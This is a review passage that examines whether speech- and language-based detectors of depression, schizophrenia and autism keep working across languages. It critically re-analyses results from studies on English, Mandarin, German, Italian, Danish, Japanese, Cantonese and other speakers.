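Every test on an unseen corpus came out near chance, even though the researchers had made the task easy. The severely depressed Germans averaged 35.9 on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, and the comparison group averaged 0.6. The researchers had also rescaled each corpus to its own minimum and maximum, which should have removed some of the differences between microphones.

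The pooled results are better, and Alghowinem and colleagues conclude that language did not affect recognition. Pooling seems to reduce accuracy by about the same amount whether or not it mixes languages. Trained separately, the Australian and American detectors were right about 81 people in total, while one detector trained on both corpora was right about 76. Combining Australian with German lowered the count from 81 to 78, and combining American with German lowered it from 62 to 56. But a pooled detector trains on labelled speakers from every test corpus, so these results show only that one model can learn several corpora at once. The study also didn't train a detector on one English corpus alone and test it on the other, so it gives no same-language drop to compare with the drop between languages.

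Kiss and Vicsi (2017) used German, Hungarian and Italian speech to predict depression severity scores rather than sort people into two groups. According to *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, their cross-lingual tests had a root mean square error (RMSE, the typical size of a prediction error, with large errors counting more) between 8.27 and 9.83. When they trained on German and Hungarian together and tested on Italian, the RMSE was 5.09.

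The paper calls 5.09 exceptionally low, but RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the patients' scores vary. A model that predicts the average score for everybody has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so if the Italian speakers had similar scores, a model could reach 5.09 without detecting much. The figures are compatible with good transfer between European languages, but they don't establish it.

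### English and Mandarin

English and Mandarin are the most tested pair in recent work. Pattanayak and colleagues, whose English-trained logistic regression classified all ten Mandarin test speakers as not depressed, also trained on 31 Mandarin speakers and tested on 23 English speakers, six of them depressed. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two encoders. The recurrent network processes a recording in sequence. The contrastive network, their own design, learns to place clips with the same diagnosis close together. The bottom row shows roughly what a detector would score by flagging everyone as depressed.

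| Method | English to Mandarin: F1 | Depressed found | Healthy cleared | Mandarin to English: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.213 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.408 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.236 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.420 |
| Recurrent network | 0.545 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.182 |
| Contrastive network | 0.332 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.505 |
| Same network, no contrastive training | 0.206 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.484 |
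| Flagging everyone | 0.67 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.41 |

None of the English-trained detectors is useful on these ten people. The recurrent network has the highest F1, but it flagged three of the five depressed speakers and three of the five healthy ones, so its flags do not separate the two groups. The Mandarin-trained detectors look better on English, but the logistic regression's F1 of 0.408 is about what flagging everyone would score, and the contrastive network's 0.505 is a little higher. Contrastive training cannot have helped that network transfer between languages, because in a zero-shot test it has been trained on only one.

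The English-to-Mandarin results are worse with the larger version of the encoder, where four of the five methods fall to an F1 of 0.12 or less. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have specialised more in the sounds of English. This is plausible but hard to test on these speakers, because a logistic regression trained on Mandarin with the larger encoder also scored below chance on the same ten people (AUC 0.45), even without a change of language. From Mandarin to English, the larger encoder helped two methods and hurt the other three.

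Hang Chen (2025), in a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, ran a similar experiment with the HuBERT encoder and a logistic regression, again using E-DAIC for English but CMDC for Mandarin. When trained on English and tested on Mandarin, the detector had an F1 of at most 0.31 and an AUC of at most 0.63. In the other direction, F1 stayed below 0.45 and AUC below 0.50. The thesis's random splitting of clips inflated its within-language scores but did not affect these zero-shot scores.

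Chen concludes that it is harder to transfer a detector from Mandarin to English than from English to Mandarin. AUC, the fairer measure here, supports this, with English to Mandarin doing slightly better in Chen's study, the only one that reports AUC in both directions. The F1 scores instead favour Mandarin to English, as they do for most of Pattanayak and colleagues' methods. Chen's explanation is that the Mandarin recordings are clean and structured, so a detector trained on them adapts badly to the hesitations and varied speaking styles of the English interviews. If so, the difference comes from the two corpora and would change with a different pair.

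*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* gives a much starker figure, reporting that the accuracy of an English-trained model "plummeted" to 48.72% on Mandarin. It attributes this figure to studies cited in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), but gives no corpus or number of speakers. The figure does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 paper, which reports 81.1% accuracy on Mandarin for the paper's own method of adapting an English-trained model to Mandarin speech. The abstract also says that this method beat models trained only on English by 21.9% on average. If that means percentage points on the Mandarin test, the English-only models averaged about 59%.

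A result near 50% would be consistent with the other experiments, but 48.72% isn't a reliable measure of the language gap until someone identifies the experiment behind it. The 81.1% is also questionable because Pattanayak and colleagues report that Qin and colleagues split their data by sample rather than by speaker.

Other recent work on this language pair does not test zero-shot transfer. *M3L* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses multilingual encoders and trains its detector on English and Chinese interviews together.

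### An Italian detector on Chinese and English speakers

The most informative zero-shot results come from Ishikawa and Duke, because they tested a single detector on four outside corpora. Besides the Chinese text detector described earlier, they rebuilt a public Italian detector trained on interviews from the Androids corpus. Its audio part uses 32 acoustic measurements, its text part uses a language model pretrained on Italian, and a final step combines the two. The combined detector was right about 96% of the time on Italian speakers who were not in its training data.

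| Tested on | Language | People | Audio: AUC | Text: AUC | Combined: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | Mandarin | 78 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| PDCH | Chinese | 62 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MODMA | Mandarin | 36 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The audio result on CMDC is one of the strongest zero-shot results for depression. With 26 depressed and 52 healthy speakers, the 95% interval for the AUC is about 0.65 to 0.89, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the voices of depressed Italian speakers also helps identify depressed Mandarin speakers in this corpus.

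But the same audio detector scored 0.48 on MODMA, which is also in Mandarin. MODMA is small and its interval is wide, roughly 0.28 to 0.68, but the difference between the two corpora is larger than chance would usually produce. As with the Chinese text detector, something other than language must explain the difference.

### Two studies that are easy to mistake for transfer tests

*Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection* (Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues, 2025) compared English interviews from the DAIC family with DEPTALK, a corpus of casual conversations in Spanish. Voice-based detectors had an F1 of about 0.60 in both languages, while word-based detectors had 0.70 in English and 0.45 in Spanish. Detectors that combined voice and words, using encoders fine-tuned to recognise emotions, had 0.75 in English and 0.69 in Spanish.

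The subtitle refers to a "cross-language evaluation", but the abstract gives one score per corpus and none for a model trained on English and tested on Spanish. The researchers almost certainly trained separately in each language. If so, the equal voice scores do not show that an English detector would work in Spain.

Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer in a study of multiple sclerosis, but their main results combine English and Swiss German speakers. They trained on 135 English speakers from DAIC-WOZ. The test set had 44 English speakers from the same corpus and 50 Swiss German speakers with mild multiple sclerosis, who had described the day's weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass". Average recall across all 94 people was 66%, and 74% after feature selection.

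The published recall figures imply that only 17 of the 94 test speakers scored as depressed on the questionnaire, 13 of them English speakers and four Swiss.

| Detector | Average recall | Depressed found | Not depressed, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech embeddings | 66% | 7 of 17 | 7 of 77 |
| Estimated emotion, after feature selection | 74% | 13 of 17 | 22 of 77 |

The second detector relies on a single measure called valence, an estimate of how positive a speaker sounds, which comes from an emotion model trained on English podcasts. When Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues tested the same method on the 44 English speakers alone, it found all 13 who were depressed. It also found 13 people in the mixed test. These were probably the same 13, which would mean it missed all four depressed Swiss patients. This is not certain, because the counts show that the answers from another set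 of features changed between the two tests. But at least nine of the 13 must have been English speakers, since only four Swiss patients were depressed.

So the 74% is very weak evidence of how well the detector works in German. Four depressed people are too few to measure sensitivity anyway, and antidepressants as well as the illness may have altered their speech.

### Distance between languages

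*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* argues that detectors transfer reasonably well among European languages but fail between tonal languages such as Mandarin and non-tonal ones such as English. This is plausible, since Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, but the paper's evidence is weak. For success within Europe, it cites Kiss and Vicsi, whose errors are hard to interpret, and a study of emotion recognition, not depression, in English, Italian and Spanish. For failure with Mandarin, it cites the 48.72% figure and a network that had an F1 of 81% on Chinese interviews and 67% on English ones. That network was trained separately in each language, so the comparison doesn't test transfer, and the network did better in the tonal language.

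In the direct tests, detectors did not transfer better between more closely related languages. The 2016 detectors did no better than chance between German and English, which are close relatives. The Italian audio detector ranked Mandarin speakers in CMDC much better than English speakers in E-DAIC, although Italian is closer to English. Linguistic distance may still matter, but its effect is too small to detect amid the differences between corpora.

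The broadest benchmark also cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of task. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assembled 13 datasets on depression, autism and Alzheimer's disease in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch. Detectors maintained their performance when the training and test corpora shared a language and a task, but did noticeably worse in multilingual settings and when the tasks differed.

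### Words and voice

Voice seems to transfer better than words. In the Italian tests, the audio part had a higher AUC than the text part on all three Chinese corpora, and the text part had a slightly higher AUC only on English. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the text part relies on a model pretrained on Italian, which handles Chinese characters poorly. The text part's AUC of 0.29 on CMDC means that it usually ranked depressed speakers as healthier than healthy ones, which reflects this mismatch more than any link between language and depression.

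A proper test would use a text model that handles both languages. Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues used one, XLM-RoBERTa, and its average recall was 56% on English speakers and 55% on the mixed group. The two scores are similar, but both are so close to chance that recall had little room to fall.

The Spanish study suggests that text scores also depend on the topic of conversation. A casual chat may never touch on the symptoms covered in a DAIC interview, so the low Spanish text score of 0.45 may reflect the topic more than the language. A detector that relies on how someone sounds is less affected by the topic, though it is more affected by the microphone.

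### Missed cases and false alarms

Detectors trained on English and tested on Mandarin err mostly by missing depressed speakers. With the smaller encoder, the five methods Pattanayak and colleagues tested were right in 4 of 25 decisions about depressed speakers and 22 of 25 about healthy speakers. Chen also found more missed cases than false alarms in most models.

The Italian detector shows that a detector can miss depression in one language and wrongly flag healthy speakers in another. Judging by its macro-F1 scores (0.400 on CMDC and 0.238 on E-DAIC), the combined version classified all 78 Mandarin speakers as healthy and all 275 English speakers as depressed, using the same cut-off.

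A simple detector shows how this can happen. A logistic regression flags a clip if w·h + b is above zero, where h is the clip's embedding. Suppose a new microphone, room or language shifts every embedding by the same vector d. Every clip's score then changes by w·d. The detector flags nobody if that is a large negative number and everybody if it is a large positive one. The speakers' ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the decisions become worthless. Real shifts are less uniform, and the weak AUCs above show that the ranking usually suffers too.

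A clinic would soon notice if a detector flagged everyone as depressed, but it might not notice if the detector flagged no one. Which error occurs depends on the pair of training and test corpora, so a clinic cannot predict it from published results. It would have to test the detector on local patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

### Languages with few or no tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English, Mandarin, German and Italian. In 2016 Alghowinem and colleagues gave Arabic cultures as an example of where researchers should test next. Ten years later, zero-shot depression results are hard to find for Arabic or any African language.

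There is slightly more research on South Asian languages. Chen describes a 2024 study by Maji and colleagues that used HuBERT on Bengali and English and found that the encoder's middle layers worked best both within each language and between the two. Recordings of Malayalam-speaking bilinguals reading sentences aloud in both their languages would allow a cleaner test than any of the experiments above, but the published work on them does not establish whether a detector trained in one language works in the other without further training.

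Few published studies have tested audio language models, which take in speech directly and answer in words, on depression across languages. These models don't need labelled patient data, so in principle they could work in any language they can process. The closest evidence comes from text. Ishikawa and Duke gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b transcripts of the E-DAIC interviews and asked it to estimate each person's questionnaire answers. Without any training on depression labels from that corpus, it reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.65 for a text detector trained on the interviews.

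Even so, the model's cut-off needed adjusting. It gave such low probabilities of depression that the best cut-off was about 0.15, not 0.5, and the researchers needed labelled data from English speakers to find this. They used the model only on English interviews. Running it on the Chinese and Italian transcripts they already had would be an easy next experiment, and would show whether the ranking, the cut-off or both still work in those languages.

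## Do schizophrenia detectors carry over between languages?

Voice detectors for schizophrenia lose most of their accuracy in a new language, according to the only group that has tested this directly. In *Vocal markers of schizophrenia*, later published in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Parola, Jessen and colleagues (2024) trained models on 217 patients and 221 healthy controls who spoke Danish, German or Mandarin. This test is cleaner than most of the depression experiments because speakers of all three languages seem to have done the same speaking task.

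### One task in three languages

The group had described the recordings two years earlier in *Voice patterns as markers of schizophrenia* (Parola, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022). Participants watched twelve short animations of triangles that seem to interact with each other, and said what was going on. Psychologists use this task to study how well people infer what others are thinking. The collection has more than 4,000 answers, which last about 18 seconds on average.

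| Language | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 105 | 116 |
| German | 61 | 62 |
| Mandarin | 51 | 43 |
| Japanese | 14 | 17 |

The first three rows total 217 patients and 221 controls, the same as in the transfer study, so that study almost certainly used the same people without the small Japanese group. An earlier version, a conference abstract of the same title by Parola, Rybner and colleagues (2023), included all four languages.

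The researchers tested each detector on new speakers of its training language, and then on speakers of another language. They also tried a multilingual model, which trains on speech pooled from several languages, and a mixture of experts, which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of several single-language models.

| Test | F1, three languages (2024) | F1, four languages (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| New speakers, same language | About 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
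| New speakers, another language | Substantially lower | Close to chance |
| Multilingual and mixture-of-experts models | About 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.60 |

With nearly equal numbers of patients and controls, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50. So the models that drew on several languages were no better than guessing in the later version and only slightly better in the earlier one. Neither abstract breaks the results down by language pair. The only pair either mentions is Danish to German, which the 2023 abstract gives as an example of near-chance results.

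The depression detectors may have failed in other languages because they were trained on English. That can't explain the schizophrenia results, since none of these detectors was trained or tested on English-speaking patients. Similarity between languages doesn't seem to have prevented the failures either, because Danish and German are both Germanic.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of language. The recordings came from separate studies in different countries, so the hospital, equipment and kind of patient changed along with the language. The group also reports no test between two hospitals that share a language.

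### Which vocal signs recur

The 2022 study helps to explain the failure because it looked at one vocal feature at a time. An earlier meta-analysis by the same group found that patients vary their pitch somewhat less than healthy people. It found larger differences in timing, with patients speaking more slowly, pausing more and filling less of the available time with speech. Nearly all the studies it pooled had each covered only one language.

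To test whether the pattern held in the new recordings, the researchers fitted two versions of a statistical model to each feature. One started from the assumption that the meta-analysis was about right, and the other from the assumption that patients and controls do not differ. The first should have predicted held-out data better if the earlier findings described the new speakers well, but it did so for only about half of the features.

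| Difference in patients | Danish | German | Mandarin | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less variation in pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slower speech, longer pauses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Longer turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Where the pitch and timing differences did recur, they were smaller than in the meta-analysis. Mandarin and Japanese patients may even have had shorter pauses instead of longer ones. The researchers noted that the evidence for shorter pauses disappeared when they repeated the analysis on six-second segments, which implies that the full recordings had shown some.

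A detector trained on Danish speakers could therefore learn that long pauses point to schizophrenia and apply that rule to Mandarin speakers, for whom it is useless or backwards. Training on both languages would not fix this, because a simple model has only one weight for pause length, which would have to be a compromise between the two.

Studies elsewhere in Europe have also found slower speech and longer pauses. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* describes a comparison by Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues of 45 medicated patients and 35 controls in Spain, in which the patients paused more, spoke more slowly and varied their speech less. De Boer and colleagues' Dutch detector also relied on longer silences. The evidence from Asia in the 2022 study comes from one task and 65 patients, 14 of them Japanese, which is too little to conclude that timing is a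 sign of schizophrenia only in Europe.

Flatter pitch is the better candidate for a sign of schizophrenia that holds across languages, but it is probably too weak to support a detector by itself. For instance, if patients and controls differed by 0.3 standard deviations, the patient would have the flatter pitch in only about 58 of 100 random patient-control pairs. Parola and colleagues conclude that a strong vocal profile of schizophrenia shared by all languages is unlikely.

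### Illness, drugs and task

Differences in timing between Danish and Mandarin do not explain why a detector would fail between Danish and German. Danish and German patients differed from controls in the same ways, so a detector trained on Danish should have found some usable signal in German. If its performance there really was close to chance, something other than language probably caused much of the failure.

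One reason detectors may not carry over is that the mix of patients differs between hospitals. Patients with mainly positive symptoms sound different from those with mainly negative ones. De Boer and colleagues could tell from speech alone which kind of symptom predominated in 74.2% of their Dutch patients. A detector trained at a hospital with many withdrawn patients may therefore learn to recognise withdrawal, and miss people at another hospital who talk fast and hear voices.

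In the 2022 study, patients with worse negative symptoms generally spoke more slowly and paused for longer. But most of the correlations accounted for only 5 to 16% of the variation, and they changed with the language and the rating scale. The ratings also depend partly on how clinicians judge a patient's speech, and clinicians in different countries may judge speech, or diagnose schizophrenia, differently.

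Medication is a serious second candidate because patients usually take antipsychotic drugs and healthy controls do not. Most of these drugs block D2 dopamine receptors, some more strongly than others. In the 2022 study, patients on the stronger blockers had flatter pitch and more pauses than patients on the weaker ones, and higher doses went with slower speech and longer pauses. A detector could learn the effects of the drugs commonly used in one country and then fail where psychiatrists prescribe others.

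Medication cannot fully explain why patients sound different, though. Patients in their first episode of illness sounded much like patients who had been ill for years and had presumably taken more medication. *Prosody and schizophrenia*, a small Danish study, compared 18 patients who had never taken antipsychotics with 18 controls, all of whom had grown up in Copenhagen, and found flatter speech in the patients.

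In the same Danish study, the difference between patients' and controls' speech depended on the task. Controls varied their loudness more than patients did when retelling a film clip, and varied their pitch more when telling a story from pictures in a book. A detector built on pitch variation might have worked on the picture stories and failed on the film clips, even though the speakers and the language were the same.

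Differences in task explain less of the transfer study's results, because that study seems to have kept the task constant. But people can still respond differently to the same task. Patients were much more likely than controls to give answers shorter than six seconds, and leaving those answers out brought the results closer to those of the meta-analysis. If patients at one hospital tended to give brief answers and those at another did not, a detector could wrongly treat short answers as a sign of illness.

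All this makes it less certain that language caused the drop, but it doesn't make the detectors more useful. A hospital that adopts a detector developed abroad would face differences in language, prescribing habits and patients all at once. *Natural Language Processing Markers for Psychosis and Other Psychiatric Disorders* (Corona Hernández, Corcoran and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of a workshop of clinicians, linguists and engineers, who listed drugs, context and social background among the influences on speech. They asked for more consistent recording and analysis, and for replications in other samples and languages.

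### Predicting severity in ten countries

He and colleagues report more hopeful results from a corpus of 453 patients, but on a different problem. Their models estimate the severity of eight symptoms on the 1-to-7 PANSS scale from a minute or less of speech. The corpus has no healthy controls, so the results do not show whether the models could tell patients from other people. The researchers trained the models on speech from all ten sites together and tested them on other patients from the same sites, so the study tested mixed-language training, not zero-shot transfer.

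The typical error per patient was 1.5 points or less on most symptoms, which He and colleagues regard as accurate enough to be useful. This is only modestly better than guessing the average score for every patient. The model for delusions explained 18% of the variation between patients, so its typical error was about 9% smaller than that of guessing the average. The model for unusual thoughts did best, explaining 38% of the variation, with a typical error about 21% smaller.

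Errors were consistently higher for French and Mandarin speakers than for speakers of German, Dutch and both kinds of Spanish in the corpus. This may mostly reflect differences in the spread of the true scores, because errors tend to grow with that spread. Clinicians' ratings of delusions varied widely among the French patients and the Mandarin speakers with full PANSS ratings (a standard deviation of about 2 points), but very little among the Chileans (0.6). The French result also rests on one or two people, because only a tenth of the 16 French patients were in the test set. He and colleagues acknowledge that their design confounds language with site.

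The researchers also tested the models on five new patients, each seen twice. Two spoke Spanish and three spoke Catalan, which was absent from the training data. They say the models did surprisingly well, but the individual predictions are less encouraging. Clinicians rated the patients' delusions from 1 to 5, and the model's estimates all fell between 2.6 and 3.4. At the first visit, it estimated 3.09 for a Catalan speaker rated 5 and 3.12 for another rated 1. For hallucinations, its estimates never exceeded 1.6, although every rating was at least 3.

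### Measuring coherence

Schizophrenia also affects what people say and how their words connect, and the usual way to measure this is semantic coherence. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, which it learns from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Suppose there were only two numbers per word, with bread at (0.9, 0.1), butter at (0.8, 0.2) and algebra at (0.1, 0.9). The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

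cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 0.99 for bread and butter and 0.22 for bread and algebra. Real models use hundreds of numbers per word. To score a person's speech, the software combines the word vectors in each short stretch of speech and compares each stretch with the next. "I went to the bakery for some bread" followed by "it was still warm when I got home" should score fairly high. The same opening followed by "satellites never pay rent" should score lower, and a speaker who keeps jumping between topics like this will have a low average.

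The measure depends on a word model built for one language, so it is harder to transfer to another language than a pitch measurement. Spanish and Japanese models learn from different text, and typical similarity scores differ from model to model. A cut-off that separates patients from controls in one language therefore cannot be assumed to work in another.

Detectors built on such measures do well in several languages when researchers train them on speakers of that language. *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis* used clinical interviews with 133 Chileans: 49 controls, 40 people within two years of a first psychotic episode and 44 with long-standing schizophrenia. The software computed 30 features, including pauses, the variety of words, and the coherence of stretches of five or six words. *Automated speech-fluency explanations for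 schizophrenia diagnosis* used a test in which Slovene speakers named as many words as they could in a limited time. The most useful features included pause length and the similarity between the words they named. Nakamura, Kano and colleagues (2026) recorded 104 patients and 101 controls in Japan for *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks*.

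| Language | People | Speech | Patients against controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Chile) | 93, without the first-episode group | Clinical interview | 81% accuracy |
| Slovene | 126 | Naming words | AUC 0.90, 82% accuracy |
| Japanese | 205 | Free conversation | AUC 0.87 |

All three studies retrained detectors for each language rather than testing whether a detector trained on one language works in another. They are good evidence that schizophrenia affects the words people use in quite different languages, but they provide little evidence about whether a Spanish detector would work in Slovenia.

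In Spanish, the detector separated first-episode patients from controls with 91% accuracy. But the patients averaged 18 years old and 11 years of schooling, against 39 and 15 for the controls, so the detector may have partly picked up on how teenagers talk. The study also followed the first-episode patients for 18 months to see who would be diagnosed with schizophrenia. The best model predicted this with 77.5% accuracy, and language features alone reached 75.8%. But predicting the diagnosis for everyone would have been right 70% of the time, since 28 of the 40 patients received it.

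### When the direction changes

Coherence first showed promise in English. In the research that Corona Hernández and colleagues cite, young people at high risk who later became psychotic had already shown less similarity between parts of their speech, more variation in that similarity, and less use of possessive pronouns such as "my". In the Chilean interviews, coherence scores also distinguished the groups, but the clearest pronoun difference was in indefinite pronouns, such as "someone".

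Nakamura and colleagues found that their Japanese patients' words were more similar to each other than the controls' words were. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity multiplied the odds that a speaker was a patient by 2.3. This is compatible with the finding of low coherence, because coherence compares one stretch of speech with the next, while the Japanese measure compares a person's words with one another in pairs. Someone can connect their sentences poorly and still use a narrow range of words.

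The narrowing may be a sign of schizophrenia in many languages. Nakamura and colleagues cite studies in several other languages, including Turkish, that also found higher similarity in patients. But detectors need to distinguish between kinds of similarity score. A detector trained on English to flag low similarity between sentences would tend to flag the wrong people if given Japanese scores for similarity between words, because patients score high on those.

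### A marker that English cannot have

The Japanese detector's other two markers, fewer adverbs and fewer case particles, show a more basic limit on transfer. The researchers used a statistical grouping method to pick nine of 76 measurements to represent the rest, without using the diagnoses. Of the nine, these two and the word similarity just described distinguished patients in free conversation.

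Japanese case particles are short words that follow a noun and mark its role in the sentence. In *Tarō ga ringo o tabeta*, "Tarō ate an apple", *ga* marks Tarō as the eater and *o* marks the apple as what was eaten. People often drop these particles in casual talk and rely on the listener to infer the roles. Patients used them less than controls did, which makes it less explicit who did what to whom. They did not show the same reduction in the particles that end a sentence and convey the speaker's attitude to the listener.

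English has no case particles to count. It shows who did what mainly through word order, which a speaker cannot leave out. A detector that looked for case particles would score every English speaker at zero, with or without schizophrenia. Researchers could count English prepositions instead, but that would be a new marker, and they would have to show from scratch that it is linked to schizophrenia.

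The tendency behind the marker could still be common to many languages. Nakamura and colleagues point to Turkish, which, like Japanese, builds words from clearly separable pieces. Turkish studies have found that patients use fewer determiners, which makes it harder to tell which person or thing they mean. Perhaps people with schizophrenia spell out relationships less in any language, and this is just easier to count in Japanese and Turkish. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require a measure of explicitness that works in languages with and without particles.

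The Japanese result is otherwise one of the more careful ones. The researchers kept all of a person's visits together when they split the data, chose the features using only the training set, and tested on a fifth of the participants. The sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.90 are consistent with correctly classifying 16 of 21 patients and 18 of 20 controls. With so few people in the test set, the 95% interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.74 to 0.97. Years of education differed between the groups and were known for only 121 people, though the three markers held up after adjustment for education in that subset.

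The markers also differed in how consistent they were across tasks. Patients used fewer case particles by about the same margin in free conversation, storytelling and picture description, but the drop in adverbs was much larger in conversation than in the other two tasks. Even a detector used only in Japanese would therefore have to account for the speaking task. Most of the patients had mild to moderate symptoms, so its performance on severely ill people is unknown.

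## Do autism detectors carry over between languages?

Autism detectors trained in one language have mostly failed when tested in another. Two studies from 2022 can both be right, though they seem to disagree about this, because they measured different things. One found that detectors did not transfer at all between Danish and English, while the other reported that a single model could recognise autism in both English and Cantonese.

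### Danish and American boys

*Vocal markers of autism* (Rybner and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 74 autistic and 58 non-autistic boys from Denmark and the United States. Boys in both countries retold stories. The Danish boys also described short animations of triangles, a task similar to the one in Parola and colleagues' schizophrenia research.

The researchers copied the design of an earlier detector that was right 88% of the time. They removed background noise and hum from the recordings, computed the eGeMAPS measurements, and trained support vector machines on 80% of the boys in each dataset. For every recording, they combined the votes of five versions of each detector.

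| Test | What changed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New boys from the same study, same task | The boys | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| The Danish boys, other task | The task | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Boys in the other country, story retelling | The boys, language, country and recording set-up | 0.40 and 0.45 |

Rybner and colleagues describe the last two scores as below chance. In some cases the detector misclassified every autistic boy.

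The middle row affects how to read the last one, because a detector's score generally fell when it moved between stories and animations, even though the boys, their language and the recording conditions stayed the same. Speaker leakage may even have raised those two scores, since the description suggests that the same boys were in both the training and test data.

Changing the country alters far more than changing the task does, so the fall to 0.40 and 0.45 cannot be attributed to language alone. It is unknown how much of the fall language caused, because the researchers had no second group of Danish or American boys retelling stories at another site. The American boys were somewhat older, but age is unlikely to explain the fall, because the detectors still failed when the researchers compared only boys of similar ages.

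In the first row, the same training procedure produced scores from 0.59 to 0.89 on three fairly similar datasets, the smallest of which had only 18 boys in its test set. So a clinic that retrained a published detector on its own patients could not count on matching the published score.

### Rhythm in English and Cantonese

Lau, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism*, analysed speech from 66 English speakers in the United States and 48 Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, aged 6 to 35. Half of each group was autistic. Each participant told the story of a wordless picture book, and the researchers took 20 utterances from each person.

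The researchers tested intonation and rhythm separately. For intonation, they measured the pitch at 20 evenly spaced points in each utterance, which gave 400 numbers per person. For rhythm, they used the envelope of the sound, the rise and fall of its loudness, which roughly follows the syllables. Three ways of describing the envelope gave 8,640 numbers per person. They reduced each set to fewer components, trained a linear support vector machine, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

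| Training and test speakers | Rhythm: AUC | Accuracy | Intonation: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 82% | 0.70 | 68% |
| Cantonese | 0.96 | 88% | 0.62 | 61% |
| Both languages together | 0.89 | 84% | 0.56 | 57% |

Pooling the languages barely changed the rhythm model's accuracy. Together, the two separate models classified 96 of the 114 people correctly, and the pooled model classified 95 correctly. For intonation, the number fell from about 74 to 65.

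This is better evidence of a shared sign than two separate detectors would be, because one set of weights had to work for both languages. If autism affected rhythm in opposite ways in English and Cantonese, the pooled model should have performed worse. But with thousands of measurements as input, the model could also use some mainly for English speakers and others mainly for Cantonese speakers.

Lau and colleagues tested cross-language detection only with mixed-language training, not zero-shot transfer. The two approaches can give very different results. For slurred speech in Parkinson's disease, *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports a severe imbalance between sensitivity and specificity when the training data included no patients who spoke the test language. The imbalance largely disappeared once such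 patients were included.

The two autism studies also used different measurements. The detectors that failed to carry over between Danish and English used the eGeMAPS set, which contains few timing measurements, so they had little of the information that worked best in English and Cantonese. A rhythm detector trained only on English might work on Cantonese speakers, and Lau and colleagues' recordings would be enough to test this.

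Northwestern University's press release for the study, *AI detects autism speech patterns across different languages* (2022), quotes a researcher as saying that similarities between such different languages probably reflect the genetic liability to autism. That goes beyond the result, and other explanations are possible because both groups told the same story from the same book. Autistic speakers may have found that task harder in similar ways, and a different task might not produce the same rhythm.

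Sex may partly explain the intonation result in the English sample, where 29 of the 33 autistic speakers were male, compared with 15 of the 33 others. Labelling every male speaker autistic and every female speaker non-autistic would have been right for 47 of the 66 (71%), slightly more than the intonation model. Lau and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out sex and age as explanations. Still, the intonation model failed in the Cantonese sample, where the sexes were nearly balanced. The researchers instead attribute this failure to Cantonese also using pitch to tell words apart.

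The chance-level AUC may not be 0.5 here either. The Cantonese intonation AUC of 0.62 had a p-value of 0.51 in a test that shuffled the diagnoses at random, which implies that about half of the shuffled runs scored at least as high. The rhythm scores are far above 0.62.

### Signs that recur but barely separate people

Researchers got a more positive result from much the same Danish and American recordings when they looked at one marker at a time. *Towards a cumulative science of vocal markers of autism* (Fusaroli, Grossman et al., 2021) compared 77 autistic and 72 non-autistic children and adolescents using 1,074 recordings. The autistic speakers had a higher pitch and longer pauses in both languages. Their voices also tended to be creakier, though the differences in voice quality were small.

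Two signs of autism recurred in Danish and English, yet detectors did not transfer between those languages. The size of the differences between autistic and non-autistic speakers helps to explain why. Fusaroli and colleagues had expected effects a third to a half smaller than those in published studies, because journals favour positive results. An earlier meta-analysis by the same group estimated the difference in average pitch at 0.41 standard deviations, and *Distinctive prosodic features of people with autism spectrum disorder*, which pooled 22 studies, estimated it at 0.40.

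If pitch follows a bell curve in both groups, an effect size of 0.40 means the autistic person has the higher pitch in about 61 of 100 random pairs with one person from each group. The two curves overlap by 84%. The difference may be smaller when groups are well matched. *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD*, which adjusted for age, sex and IQ, reports effect sizes of 0.08 for average pitch and 0.13 for the voice feature that differed most.

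Signs this weak are of little use to a detector, so it will rely on whatever else separates the two groups in its training data. Some of that will be specific to one task, one hospital or one set of children. Fusaroli and colleagues doubt that there is a single autistic voice. *Acoustic analysis of vowel production in adults with autism spectrum disorder* notes that published differences vary in direction as well as size, and that some may reflect the speaking task or how the recordings were processed.

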